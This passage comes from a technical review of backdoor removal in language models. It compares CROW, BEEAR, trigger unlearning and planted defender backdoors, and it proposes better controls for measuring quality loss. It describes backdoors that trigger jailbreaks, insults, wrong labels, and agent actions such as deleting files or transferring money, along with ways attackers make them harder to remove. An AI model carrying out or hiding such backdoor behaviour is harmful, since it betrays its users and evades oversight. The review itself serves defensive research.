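In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) also examine whether behaviours must match. They trained eight backdoors into the same model, removed one at a time, and measured the effect on the other seven. Two backdoors switch the output to French or German, two make its tone positive or negative, two change it to upper or lower case, and two print "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger is three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

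To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the passages and left the rest of each passage unchanged, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger and continue the text normally. At 1,024 passages per step, the model saw about 200 triggered passages and 20,000 clean ones. They trained a control model on the same kind of text without triggers.

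In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The control left all eight backdoors working, so further training alone doesn't explain the suppression. The effect mostly ran in both directions, except for the two backdoors that produce fixed sentences. Removing these weakened some other backdoors, but removing other kinds of backdoor left both with an ASR near 100%. This exception matters in practice because the insult backdoors in most other experiments also produce a fixed phrase.

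Removal can therefore spread between quite different behaviours, such as writing in German and writing in capitals. This seems to contradict the failures of the dummy-backdoor method and Li and Kim's method across tasks. One possible reason is that all eight backdoors interrupt the same kind of text after the same kind of trigger. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to ignore any group of three rare words. When they changed the trigger of the positive-tone backdoor to ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-tone one, though removing the positive-tone backdoor weakened the French one.

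#### Predicting the spread from changes in activations

To explain the pattern, they measured how much each removal changes the model's activations. Let d_ℓ(b′, b) be the average distance between the activations of component ℓ before and after the removal of backdoor b′, on prompts that contain the trigger for b. The cross activation shift distance compares this with the change from removing b itself:

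$$\text{CASD}(b', b) = \sum_\ell \big| d_\ell(b', b) - d_\ell(b, b) \big|$$

If removing the German backdoor changes three components by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 on prompts with the French trigger, and removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the distance is 0.2. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR was about 0.9. ASR typically stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

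The measure compares how much each component changes but not the direction of the change, so two removals can have a distance of zero and still do different things. Computing it also requires the trigger for b, so a defender can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone. It is more useful as evidence that removal spreads when it causes similar changes inside the model.

#### Triggers from the original pretraining

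Most experiments plant the attacker's backdoor through brief training at the end, which might make it unusually easy to remove. Bouger and colleagues therefore also used Gaperon, a French-English model family whose developers deliberately included triggers for French and German in the original pretraining data. The researchers added the other six backdoors later.

In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either language trigger removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which was added after pretraining, also weakened both language triggers. A defender would face the same order of events, adding a backdoor to a model that already had the attacker's from pretraining. But this worked with only some of the added backdoors, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which one to plant. The defender doesn't need the attacker's trigger, but does need to plant a backdoor whose removal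 causes internal changes similar to those from removing the attacker's.

### Planted backdoors in agents that use tools

Huang and colleagues tested the same strategy on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a bank's payment system. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that were triggered by a place name, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal tone. The backdoors caused malicious actions that included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. Each backdoor worked almost every time with its trigger and almost never without it.

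In each of 115 experiments, the model first received an attacker's backdoor and then a defender's backdoor with a different trigger and action. Adding the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the attacker's backdoors before the defender had begun to remove anything. The paper lists the others as 19 rerouted, 10 partly preserved and 15 fully intact, which appear to be percentages because they add up to 44. In a rerouted backdoor, the attacker's trigger sets off the defender's action, much like the overwriting that Lin and colleagues describe.

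In the main jailbreak experiments with the dummy backdoor, by contrast, planting alone hardly changed the attacker's ASR. The attacker's and the defender's triggers both led to harmful answers, so the new training did not conflict with what the attacker's trigger did. In the agent experiments, the new training taught a different action, which could replace the old one.

The type of trigger also mattered. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the attacker's backdoor never survived intact. For each type of trigger, the model was trained to output a particular phrase saying that the trigger was present. Huang and colleagues suggest that the attacker's trigger came to produce the defender's action because both triggers shared this phrase. If so, the effect depends partly on how they built the backdoors, and a backdoor that acts without outputting such a phrase might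 be less vulnerable.

The defender then removed the planted backdoor in one of two ways. In the first, the model learned to carry out the user's task as if the trigger weren't there. This left the attacker's ASR below 5% in 21 of 22 runs and lowered utility by about four points. In the second, the model learned to announce the trigger and decline the malicious action, which left the attacker's ASR below 5% in only 14 of 18 runs. The number of runs is small, but the first method seems better.

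An attacker can make this defence less reliable by inserting several backdoors into the same model. When models contained two to four, the defender's planting step erased only 28 of 78 attacker backdoors (36%). Removing the defender's planted backdoor still brought 19 of 21 attacker backdoors below an ASR of 5%. Even when the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and removed that backdoor directly, 8 of 60 ASR measurements on the attacker's other backdoors stayed above 5%.

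The defender in these experiments didn't know the attacker's trigger or action, so they assume less than the dummy-backdoor method does. But the researchers chose both backdoors from the same short list and trained them into the same kind of tool-using task. As with Locphylax, the defender relies on knowing the task instead of the trigger, and a real attacker may choose a task the defender didn't anticipate.

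## Comparisons by other groups with new triggers and models

CROW and BEEAR never use the trigger, but their developers tested them mostly on fixed phrases in Llama-2 and Mistral. It is harder for a defence to work on triggers, attack goals and models that played no part in its development. Four papers by other groups offer evidence on this, as each compares a new defence with CROW, BEEAR or both. None of the papers includes latent adversarial training in its comparison.

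### Jailbreak backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B

Iwahana and colleagues compared both defences with their dummy-backdoor method on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B with jailbreak backdoors, triggered by a random string, Shakespearean style or a grammatical template. The ASRs, with MT-Bench scores in brackets, were:

| Defence | Random string | Style | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84% (5.30) | 92.93% (5.21) | 77.78% (5.04) |
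| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58% (5.40) | 87.88% (5.44) | 24.24% (5.32) |
| Pruning | 74.75% (5.49) | 91.92% (5.03) | 70.71% (5.31) |
| Quantisation | 82.83% (5.12) | 87.88% (4.91) | 68.69% (4.84) |
| CROW | 75.76% (5.16) | 90.91% (5.31) | 76.77% (4.89) |
| BEEAR | 8.08% (1.59) | 58.59% (4.74) | 16.16% (4.56) |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01% (5.44) | 7.07% (5.42) | 2.02% (5.19) |

CROW had almost no effect. Out of 99 test requests, it reduced successful attacks by eight for the random string, two for the style and one for the syntax. Pruning did about as well, although it only set the smaller half of the LoRA correction's weights to zero, about 0.15% of the model.

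Like "BadMagic", the random string is an odd word at a random place in the prompt. CROW had worked well against "BadMagic" insults, so an unfamiliar type of trigger can't be the only reason CROW failed here.

BEEAR lowered ASR much more, but its results depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was the random string, BEEAR ruined the model, probably by making it refuse nearly everything, including harmless questions. Gibberish output is a less likely explanation because it would have raised ASR in this test.

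The style backdoor still worked on 58.59% of requests after BEEAR. Some of these successes may come from the rewriting itself, as with the Bible-style requests. BEEAR's best overall result was on the syntax backdoor, where one request in six still succeeded.

BEEAR also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, so fine-tuning on refusals is a useful comparison. BEEAR had a lower ASR than fine-tuning for all three triggers, which suggests that the perturbation helps. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods used different learning rates and BEEAR also trains on ordinary prompts.

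Iwahana and colleagues ran each defence once, without tuning its settings. They used α = 10 for CROW and layer 10 for BEEAR, both close to values that the original developers found to work. The lack of tuning is realistic, but a defender without triggered inputs can still measure utility and would not have released a model that scored 1.59 on MT-Bench.

### CROW's original attacks with a different training recipe

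Li and Kim came closest to repeating the original CROW experiments. They used the same insult and refusal tasks, the same five attacks and the same two sizes of Llama-2. After CROW, the average ASR for insults was 8.7% in the smaller model and 24.5% in the larger one. For refusals, the averages were 51.4% and 68.4%. In the original experiments, Min and colleagues had reported averages between 0.5% and 7% for these four cases. In the larger model, the trigger "BadMagic" still caused refusals on 98.98% of triggered instructions after CROW, compared with 100% before.

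Li and Kim's backdoors were harder to remove, although their average ASRs before any defence were slightly lower than those of Min and colleagues in all four cases. The training recipe is therefore a more likely cause than the strength of the backdoors. Li and Kim applied CROW to all the weights for five epochs on 200 clean examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was 0.00001.

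Plain fine-tuning with this recipe did not weaken the backdoors. Average ASR went from 28.2% to 29.2% for insults in the smaller model and from 82.0% to 82.7% for refusals. When Li and Kim fine-tuned only a LoRA adapter, with a learning rate of 0.0002, the averages fell to 10.2% and 52.3%. The first figure is almost the same as Min and colleagues' result for plain fine-tuning, and the second is somewhat lower than theirs. Li and Kim tested CROW only in the setting where fine-tuning had no effect, because CROW needs access to the model's hidden states and they assumed that a defender in the adapter setting doesn't have it.

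The quality scores fit this explanation. After CROW, Li and Kim's model with the "BadMagic" insult backdoor scored 5.54 on MT-Bench and had an ASR of 21.11%. Min and colleagues' model scored 3.80 and had an ASR of 0.53%. Stronger training apparently removes more of the backdoor but also reduces the model's quality more.

Li and Kim used one recipe for all methods for fairness, and they criticise earlier evaluations for results that depend on very large learning rates. That concern is reasonable, but a single low rate can disadvantage methods that need larger changes to the weights. Even so, CROW's average ASR was 19 to 31 points lower than that of plain fine-tuning with the same recipe in each of the four cases, so the consistency penalty clearly has an effect on Llama-2.

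### Classification, chat and edited weights

The other two papers come from largely the same group. *Lethe* tests BEEAR on five models, from GPT2-XL with 1.5 billion weights to 7-billion-weight versions of Llama, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1. *Plato's Form* tests both CROW and BEEAR on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Most of the experiments involve classification, where the attacker wants the model to give a chosen label, such as "joy", to any message that contains the trigger.

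Each paper proposes its own method. Lethe merges the suspect model with a clean one and adds dictionary definitions of a prompt's keywords to the prompt. The definitions alone do little. On one task, a composite trigger in Llama-2 still had an ASR of 98.2%. ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form*, averages the weight differences between pairs of backdoored and clean models into a "prototype" of a backdoor. It then shrinks the parts of the suspect model's fine-tuning update that resemble this prototype. This requires the model's weights from before fine-tuning.

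Both papers include backdoors made by editing weights. BadEdit needs only about 15 examples to change a few layers so that a rare word produces a chosen output. The group used ROME and MEMIT, two methods for editing facts stored in a model, to tie a trigger such as "tq" to a label.

The table shows the results from all four papers. Each figure is an average over the triggers or attacks named in its row and, if there are several tasks, over those tasks as well.

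| Paper | Model | Attacker's goal | Trigger or attack | Defence and settings | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreaks | Random string, style, syntax | CROW, α = 10, learning rate 0.0001 | 84.8% | 81.1% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreaks | Random string, style, syntax | BEEAR, layer 10 | 84.8% | 27.6% |
| Li and Kim | Llama-2-7B | Insults | Five standard attacks | CROW, learning rate 0.00001 | 28.2% | 8.7% |
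| Li and Kim | Llama-2-7B | Refusals | Five standard attacks | CROW, learning rate 0.00001 | 82.0% | 51.4% |
| Li and Kim | Llama-2-13B | Insults | Five standard attacks | CROW, learning rate 0.00001 | 52.4% | 24.5% |
| Li and Kim | Llama-2-13B | Refusals | Five standard attacks | CROW, learning rate 0.00001 | 87.7% | 68.4% |
| *Plato's Form* | Llama-3-8B | Chosen label | A word, several words, a topic | CROW | 99.9% | 26.4% |
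| *Plato's Form* | Llama-3-8B | Chosen label | Edited weights (BadEdit) | CROW | 89.1% | 62.8% |
| *Plato's Form* | Mistral-7B | Chosen label | A word, several words, a topic | CROW | 93.0% | 40.1% |
| *Plato's Form* | Mistral-7B | Chosen label | Edited weights (BadEdit) | CROW | 96.4% | 59.6% |
| *Plato's Form* | Llama-3-8B | Unwanted chat replies | Three attacks | CROW | 79.5% | 13.7% |
| *Plato's Form* | Mistral-7B | Unwanted chat replies | Three attacks | CROW | 86.6% | 34.9% |
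| *Lethe* | Five models | Chosen label | Two words together | BEEAR, layer 9 or 16 | 94.8% | 37.6% |
| *Lethe* | Five models | Chosen label | Edited weights (BadEdit, ROME, MEMIT) | BEEAR, layer 9 or 16 | 92.8% | 7.7% |
| *Lethe* | Three models | Harmful chat replies | Topics spread over several turns | BEEAR, layer 9 or 16 | 59.3% | 15.8% |

(Li and Kim's published average for undefended refusals in Llama-2-13B is 84.75%, but the five figures behind it average 87.75%.)

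CROW weakened most of the backdoors in *Plato's Form* but rarely removed them, and it damaged the models. Average accuracy over all the classification tests fell from about 82% to 65% on Llama-3-8B and from 83% to 66% on Mistral-7B. Because of this damage, some low ASRs are weak evidence that a backdoor is gone. For example, CROW reduced the ASR of a BadEdit backdoor in Mistral to zero on CoLA, a task where the model decides whether a sentence is grammatical. But the model's accuracy on CoLA was 30.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped doing the task and gave nearly every sentence the same label.

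CROW was especially poor at removing backdoors inserted by editing weights. On Llama-3-8B, BadEdit's average ASR was 62.8% after CROW and 23.3% after plain fine-tuning, with similar accuracy of 58% and 56%. One possible reason is that BadEdit changes only a few layers, while CROW's loss averages over all of them, so a sharp change at one layer adds little to the penalty. The fine-tuning baseline may also have trained for much longer. According to the paper, such methods take hundreds of minutes per model, whereas CROW took a few minutes in its original experiments.

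In *Lethe*, BEEAR removed most edited backdoors but did poorly against the composite trigger, which requires both "instantly" and "frankly". On the emotion task with Llama-2, this trigger still worked on 83.4% of messages after BEEAR. Plain fine-tuning left ASR at 100%, while neural attention distillation, originally a defence for image classifiers, reduced it to 17.1%. BEEAR lowered accuracy only from 91.3% to 89.8%, so it does not always cause the collapse that Iwahana and colleagues saw.

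*Plato's Form* reports better results for BEEAR than for CROW on the backdoors where it gives figures for both. On Llama-3-8B, with a topic as the trigger in the emotion task, ASR was 12.8% and accuracy was 88.3% after BEEAR, compared with 35.2% and 55.4% after CROW. For a BadEdit backdoor on Mistral in the same task, ASR was 27.4% after BEEAR and 72.7% after CROW.

However, BEEAR has an advantage over CROW because it uses more information. *Plato's Form* classes it as a defence that requires knowledge of the attacker's target output, which CROW does not need. In a classification task, this could be the label that the attacker chose. With only six possible emotions, knowing that label would rule out most of the behaviours that BEEAR's inner search might otherwise find.

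### Possible reasons for CROW's weaker results

CROW did much worse in these tests than in its original experiments, and no single change explains why. The attack goal probably matters for jailbreaks. CROW's clean examples normally contain no harmful requests, so they don't train the model to refuse them. Fine-tuning on refusals does, and it beat CROW on all three jailbreak backdoors. But the attack goal can't explain Li and Kim's results, because they used the same goals as Min and colleagues.

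The use of newer models is a weaker explanation. In *Plato's Form*, CROW did better on Llama-3-8B than on Mistral-7B, even though Min and colleagues had developed it partly on a Mistral model of the same size. Llama-3.1-8B might still differ in a relevant way, but only testing the original insult and refusal backdoors in that model would show whether it does.

The penalty weight α is also unlikely to be the main problem in the jailbreak test. Iwahana and colleagues set it to 10, close to the 11 that Min and colleagues used for refusals. On CodeLlama, values that high had removed the backdoor completely and visibly reduced quality. In the jailbreak test, MT-Bench scores changed by at most 0.15 points in any of the three models. CROW seems to have changed these models very little, which suggests that the problem lies in the learning rate or another part of the procedure.

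Iwahana and colleagues mixed 200 poisoned examples with 20,000 clean ones, a rate of about 1%. This is similar to the rate in the original CROW experiments, so heavier poisoning doesn't explain their result either. The poisoning rate may matter in other tests, since the composite-trigger attack in *Lethe* used a rate of 10%, and Wei and colleagues poisoned 15% of the data when they found that a CROW-style baseline failed on vision-language models.

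The high ASRs with the trigger after CROW reflect a backdoor that was still working, not refusals that the keyword check missed. On requests without a trigger, the same check counted the three models as failing to refuse only 1% to 6% of the time, almost exactly as before CROW. If CROW had made the models refuse in unusual words, this rate would have risen too.

The gentle recipe is the best explanation for the results of Li and Kim. For the jailbreak backdoors, a plausible explanation is that CROW's training data lacks harmful requests, but nobody has tested this by adding such requests, paired with refusals, to the clean set. Running CROW at several learning rates on the same backdoored models would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the recipe.

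### Tests by the developers of rival methods

All four groups were promoting their own defence, and in each paper the new method performed best overall. Researchers usually spend more effort on their own method than on the baselines, even when they try to be fair.

A method can score much worse as a baseline than in the paper that introduced it. *Lethe* reported that its method brought ASR below 9% in every classification test. The same method was a baseline in *Plato's Form*, where Lethe left ASRs between 9.2% and 75.9% on two tasks and two attacks that both papers include. *Plato's Form* used different models and assumes the defender lacks the original training data, which Lethe's design relies on. Six of the seven people who wrote *Plato's Form* had also worked on *Lethe*. If a method can do this much worse when mostly the same people test it, CROW's poor scores as a baseline can't all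 be evidence against its underlying idea.

For the jailbreak test, Iwahana and colleagues followed the implementation of CROW in the code for BackdoorLLM, and two of that benchmark's developers also worked on CROW. A programming error is therefore less likely than it would be in a reimplementation from the paper, but the default settings may still be unsuitable for a different attack goal and model.

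### Evidence from models in public use

These four papers test CROW and BEEAR on models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, and the researchers planted all the backdoors themselves with published attacks. The results show how the defences perform against a wider range of known attacks, but they can't show how well either would work against an attacker who had kept a new method secret, or on a much larger model that a company had already released.

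That kind of evidence would be hard to get. A company that applied CROW or BEEAR to a suspect model before release couldn't measure the effect on ASR, because it wouldn't know the trigger. It could show that the model remained useful, but until someone discovered the trigger, it couldn't tell whether the repair had worked or whether the model had ever had a backdoor.

*Plato's Form* proposes a service that would repair models before their owners release them. It lists TrojAI Detect and a CalypsoAI platform as related commercial products, and describes such products as offering risk assessment, adversarial testing and safety scans. Once the prototypes exist, ProtoPurify takes five to ten minutes per model, so a service could treat many models without first checking which ones have a backdoor. Harm to clean models would then matter a great deal, because their owners would lose accuracy for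 no benefit. ProtoPurify lowered the accuracy of two clean classifiers by 1.6 and 2.6 points.

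## Measurements of generative quality after removal

A service that repairs every model as a precaution needs to know how much the repair damages a model. Papers on language models usually estimate this by comparing the repaired model's test score with the backdoored model's. Using a different test or comparison model can change the estimate, and even its sign.

### What the usual tests measure

MT-Bench, the usual test for chat models, has 80 questions in areas such as writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up question. In the CROW experiments, Min and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade only the first answer, because most of their backdoored models follow single instructions rather than hold conversations. Their scores therefore don't measure whether a purified model can keep track of a conversation.

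An average over 80 answers is also imprecise. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the average has a standard error of about 0.28, so a difference of 0.2 between two models may be due to chance. Judge models also tend to give long, fluent answers higher grades and can miss factual errors in them. Severe damage still lowers the score, as BEEAR's failure on Llama-3.1-8B showed.

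Multiple-choice tests take less compute and need no judge. Besides MMLU, researchers often use HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The tester usually counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model doesn't write anything. If a repair lowers the probability of the correct option from 0.9 to 0.3 and no other option exceeds 0.25, the answer still counts as correct.

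Errors accumulate in written answers. If a model damaged by backdoor removal makes a serious mistake at 1% of tokens, it would spoil only one in 100 single-token answers, but 87% of its 200-token answers would contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent. Such a model could score only a point lower on a multiple-choice test and still be useless for writing.

In *Ghost Hunt*, a LessWrong post of November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that activation steering does to a model's written answers. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. They tried to use it to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. A vector built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents worked no better than random vectors. A vector built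 from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

The study is a reason for caution when the only evidence of preserved utility is a multiple-choice score, such as the MMLU results for targeted latent adversarial training. It is not evidence that fine-tuning defences do hidden damage, because steering may damage a model differently. Fine-tuning includes a loss on clean text, which can correct some of the harm as it arises.

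Code tests such as HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, require the model to write programs. The tester runs each program and checks its results, so no judge is needed. But a program can pass and still be insecure or contain unwanted lines. CROW's code backdoor inserts a command that prints "pwned", which doesn't change what a function returns, so a program containing it could pass every test.

Min and colleagues used HumanEval in their code experiments, but their main results for the two CodeLlama models include only attack success rates and MT-Bench scores, not pass rates. Only one in eight MT-Bench questions is about coding, so their claim that CROW keeps the models useful for code has little direct support.

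### CROW's scores before and after the defence

The MT-Bench scores from CROW's main experiments, averaged over the five attacks in the first six rows, were:

| Model and task | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | CROW | CROW compared with no defence | CROW compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 | +1.26 | −1.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
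| Llama-2-13B, insults | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 | +1.94 | −0.89 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B, insults | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 | +0.52 | −1.37 |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 | −0.64 | −0.57 |
| CodeLlama-7B, code | 3.00 | 4.76 | 3.95 | +0.95 | −0.81 |
| CodeLlama-13B, code | 3.18 | 4.83 | 4.53 | +1.35 | −0.30 |

Min and colleagues conclude that CROW preserves helpfulness, with scores "on par with or exceeding undefended models". Average scores rose for the insult and code backdoors, but CROW lowered the score in all 15 models with refusal backdoors. Some of these drops are small enough to be chance individually, but chance does not explain a drop in all 15.

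CROW scored lower than plain fine-tuning in all 32 combinations of model, task and attack. Fine-tuning is often not a real alternative because it leaves many of the backdoors working, but it shows roughly how much quality 100 clean examples can restore. Where Min and colleagues tested the consistency penalty without the perturbation, the penalty alone accounted for most of the difference from fine-tuning.

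Their own comparisons are also inconsistent. For CodeLlama-13B, they describe CROW's score of 4.53 as close to those of undefended models, but they compare it with the fine-tuned model's 4.83. The undefended model scored 3.18.

The gains on the insult task are mostly due to how poorly the backdoored models performed to begin with. Before any defence, the Llama-2-7B model with the multi-trigger insult backdoor scored 1.00, and the other four scored about 3. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat scored above 6.2 in the BEEAR experiments and in those of Li and Kim. The grading procedures may have differed, but a gap of more than three points is hard to explain by grading alone. The insult models answered ordinary questions badly even without a trigger, so they fail the attacker's requirement that the model seem normal.

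A defence appears to improve quality more when the starting model is worse. CROW raised the multi-trigger model's score from 1.00 to 3.89 and the VPI model's from 3.08 to 3.69, so the first gained almost five times as much although both ended at about the same quality. On Mistral, the average gain for insults falls from 0.52 to 0.06 if the multi-trigger model, which rose from 1.40 to 3.75, is excluded.

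For the five insult backdoors in Llama-2-7B, scores ranged from 1.00 to 3.08 before the defence, from 5.15 to 5.38 after fine-tuning, and from 3.68 to 3.89 after CROW. The final score depended on the defence and hardly at all on the starting score, so for each defence the change in score mainly reflects how low the starting score was.

The original Llama-2-7B-Chat isn't an ideal comparison either. The attacker fine-tuned it on harmless Alpaca examples as well as the poison, and those examples may also have changed its quality. A fair comparison needs a model fine-tuned on the same Alpaca examples without the poison.

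### The never-poisoned twin

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed comparing a backdoored image classifier with a twin trained using the same recipe, schedule and random seed, but with the original version of each poisoned example. They apply the same defence to both models and call the twin's loss the tare, after the container weight that a scale subtracts.

Let Q_p and Q_t be the scores of the poisoned model and the twin before the defence, and Q′_p and Q′_t their scores afterwards. Then

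$$\underbrace{Q_p - Q_p'}_{\text{reported cost}} = \underbrace{(Q_t - Q_t')}_{\text{tare}} + \underbrace{\big[(Q_p - Q_p') - (Q_t - Q_t')\big]}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The reported cost is the figure that papers normally publish. The interaction is the difference that the poisoning makes to it. An invented example with MT-Bench scores could look like this:

| | Before defence | After defence | Loss |
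|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 2.5 | 3.8 | −1.3 |
| Never-poisoned twin | 5.5 | 4.3 | 1.2 |

A paper that tested only the poisoned model would report an improvement of 1.3 points. The same defence makes a healthy model 1.2 points worse. The interaction is −1.3 − 1.2 = −2.5.

The poisoned model started three points lower, and ordinary training on clean data may have repaired damage unrelated to the backdoor, so we can't conclude that removing the backdoor improved the model by 2.5 points. Xu and colleagues found that a lower starting score can produce a positive or negative interaction, depending on what lowered it. They therefore report the tare next to the published loss in quality but don't claim to know which part of that loss comes from removal. They also compare the two final scores, and in the example the poisoned model ends up half a point below its twin.

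Xu and colleagues credit a 2025 survey by Abad and colleagues with recommending this control, which measures how much a defence reduces the performance of a never-poisoned model. They note that Peng and colleagues and Tong and colleagues reported this loss for their own defences. But Xu and colleagues also checked six papers that introduced widely used defences or the benchmark for them, including those on ANP, NAD and FT-SAM, and found that none had measured it.

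### Results for image classifiers

Xu and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of attacks and defences for image classifiers. They planted a BadNets backdoor in a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned, and repeated the procedure with eleven random seeds. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so each twin's training data contained ten poisoned images, too few for the attack to work. Twins trained without poisoned images gave tares that differed by at most 0.35 points.

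All eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy. The results for seven of them, in percentage points, were:

| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

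The eighth, anti-backdoor learning, lowered the twin's score by 33.2 points. This defence tries to find poisoned training examples and unlearn them. The dataset had almost none, so the defence may have unlearned good examples instead.

The reported loss of quality can be misleadingly low or high. Fine-pruning seems to improve the model slightly, but it lowers a clean model's score by about a point. SAU lowers the twin's score almost twice as much as the poisoned model's. Fine-tuning hardly affects a clean model, and with twins that had no poisoned images at all, its tare of 0.07 could be zero.

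If a defender repairs many models and a share p of them are backdoored, the expected cost per model is

$$(1-p)\,(\text{tare}) + p\,(\text{reported cost})$$

SAU has a smaller reported drop than NAD (1.39 points against 2.10), but if one model in ten has a backdoor, its expected drop is larger (2.57 points against 0.51). Such reversals are not general, since Xu and colleagues found a few for BadNets but none that held up for WaNet or Blend.

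BackdoorBench chooses ANP's pruning threshold by measuring attack success on triggered test images, which a defender doesn't have. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that doesn't use attack success, ANP's tare rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. Using the trigger to choose settings can therefore make a defence look less damaging to the model as well as more effective.

How much performance a model loses also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Models without a backdoor lost 3.79 points after fine-pruning when the defender had 1% of the clean training data, and 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. Drops reported in different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the defenders had similar amounts of data.

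#### A training schedule that reverses the sign

BackdoorBench trains each classifier for 100 epochs and normally lowers the learning rate gradually. For three of its sixteen attacks, including WaNet and IAB, the configuration schedules the first reduction for epoch 100, when training ends, so the learning rate never falls and the resulting models are under-trained. The attacks' original code used this schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, where the reduction did take place.

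Fine-tuning such a model on clean images partly completes its training, so accuracy goes up. To show that the schedule causes this, Xu and colleagues changed only that setting, for WaNet and in the opposite direction for BadNets. They averaged the tare over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD:

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before defence | Average tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (as supplied) | 91.50% | −1.84 |
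| WaNet | Falls | 94.18% | 0.78 |
| BadNets | Falls (as supplied) | 93.71% | 0.50 |
| BadNets | Never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 |

The same defences thus seem to improve or damage a clean model depending on how well it was trained beforehand. The defence effectiveness rating (DER) hides this because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero loss.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite the benchmark, and found two whose claims of no lost accuracy depend on the under-trained models. One is the 2024 paper on TSBD, a defence by Weilin Lin and colleagues, which reports an average accuracy of 91.34% before the defence and 91.70% after it. Xu and colleagues also ran TSBD on the never-poisoned twins from the WaNet experiment, which had no backdoor to remove. It raised their accuracy by 1.11 points with the supplied schedule and lowered it by 2.59 points with the corrected one.

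CROW's insult results follow the same pattern. The starting models are impaired, further training raises their quality to a level that depends mainly on the defence, and the difference looks like a benefit. The impairment probably has a different cause, since those models came from a separate poisoning procedure.

### Controls in language-model experiments

Xu and colleagues also tried their method on language models in an exploratory check. They trained eight copies of Qwen2.5-7B to give a fixed response to a rare trigger word, paired each with a clean twin, and applied fine-tuning and fine-pruning. The backdoored models lost an average of 11.46 points on MMLU, which was 1.37 points more than their twins lost. It is uncertain which group loses more, because the sign of this difference changed when they corrected how they drew the defender's data. They rest no claim on these results, because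 they ran both defences at settings that nobody would use in practice. The check makes it plausible that a defence can cause most of the same loss in a clean language model, but the size of the loss is weak evidence about a normal repair.

RACER, which adapts CROW to models that take images as input, offers more relevant evidence because it reduced accuracy more in clean models than in backdoored ones. As with SAU, testing only backdoored models would have understated the harm. The tests used questions about pictures, so they don't show how RACER affects longer answers.

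Bouger and colleagues used another kind of control, the backdoored model after further training on text without triggers. If it loses as much ability as the models that learned to ignore a trigger, further training explains the loss and the removal itself does no additional damage. Xu and colleagues quote Bouger and colleagues as attributing the loss to "the cost of continual pretraining itself". This control separates the effect of removal from that of further training, but it starts from the backdoored model, so it can't show how the same defence would affect a model without a backdoor. The utility tests were HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and MMLU, all multiple-choice, so damage to the text the models generate could have gone unnoticed.

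The most informative comparison available for CROW is with plain fine-tuning. Both start from the same backdoored model and use 100 clean Alpaca examples, so any impairment in that model affects both. If the training recipes were otherwise alike, CROW's extra penalty lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.23 to 1.50 points on average, depending on the model and task. A user may well accept this moderate loss to get rid of a backdoor, but quality was not preserved. The effect on a clean model remains unknown, though MT-Bench scores from the jailbreak test on a clean Llama-2-7B would have shown it.

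### What a sound quality report would contain

A sound report would focus on the four scores in the twin table and include plain fine-tuning on the same clean examples as a second defence for comparison. The researchers would publish the final scores as well as the changes, and would report gains instead of rounding them to zero. They would also state how much clean data the defender had and choose all settings without using triggered inputs. They would repeat the training several times with different seeds to estimate how much of a difference is due to chance.

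For a chat model, the tests should include written answers to first and follow-up questions, and people should read a sample of them in case the judge model missed something. For a programming model, the tests should measure pass rates on coding tasks and check for insecure or unwanted lines. Because MT-Bench and the multiple-choice tests contain no harmful requests, the report should also give refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests without a trigger. Multiple-choice scores are still useful for detecting a loss of knowledge.

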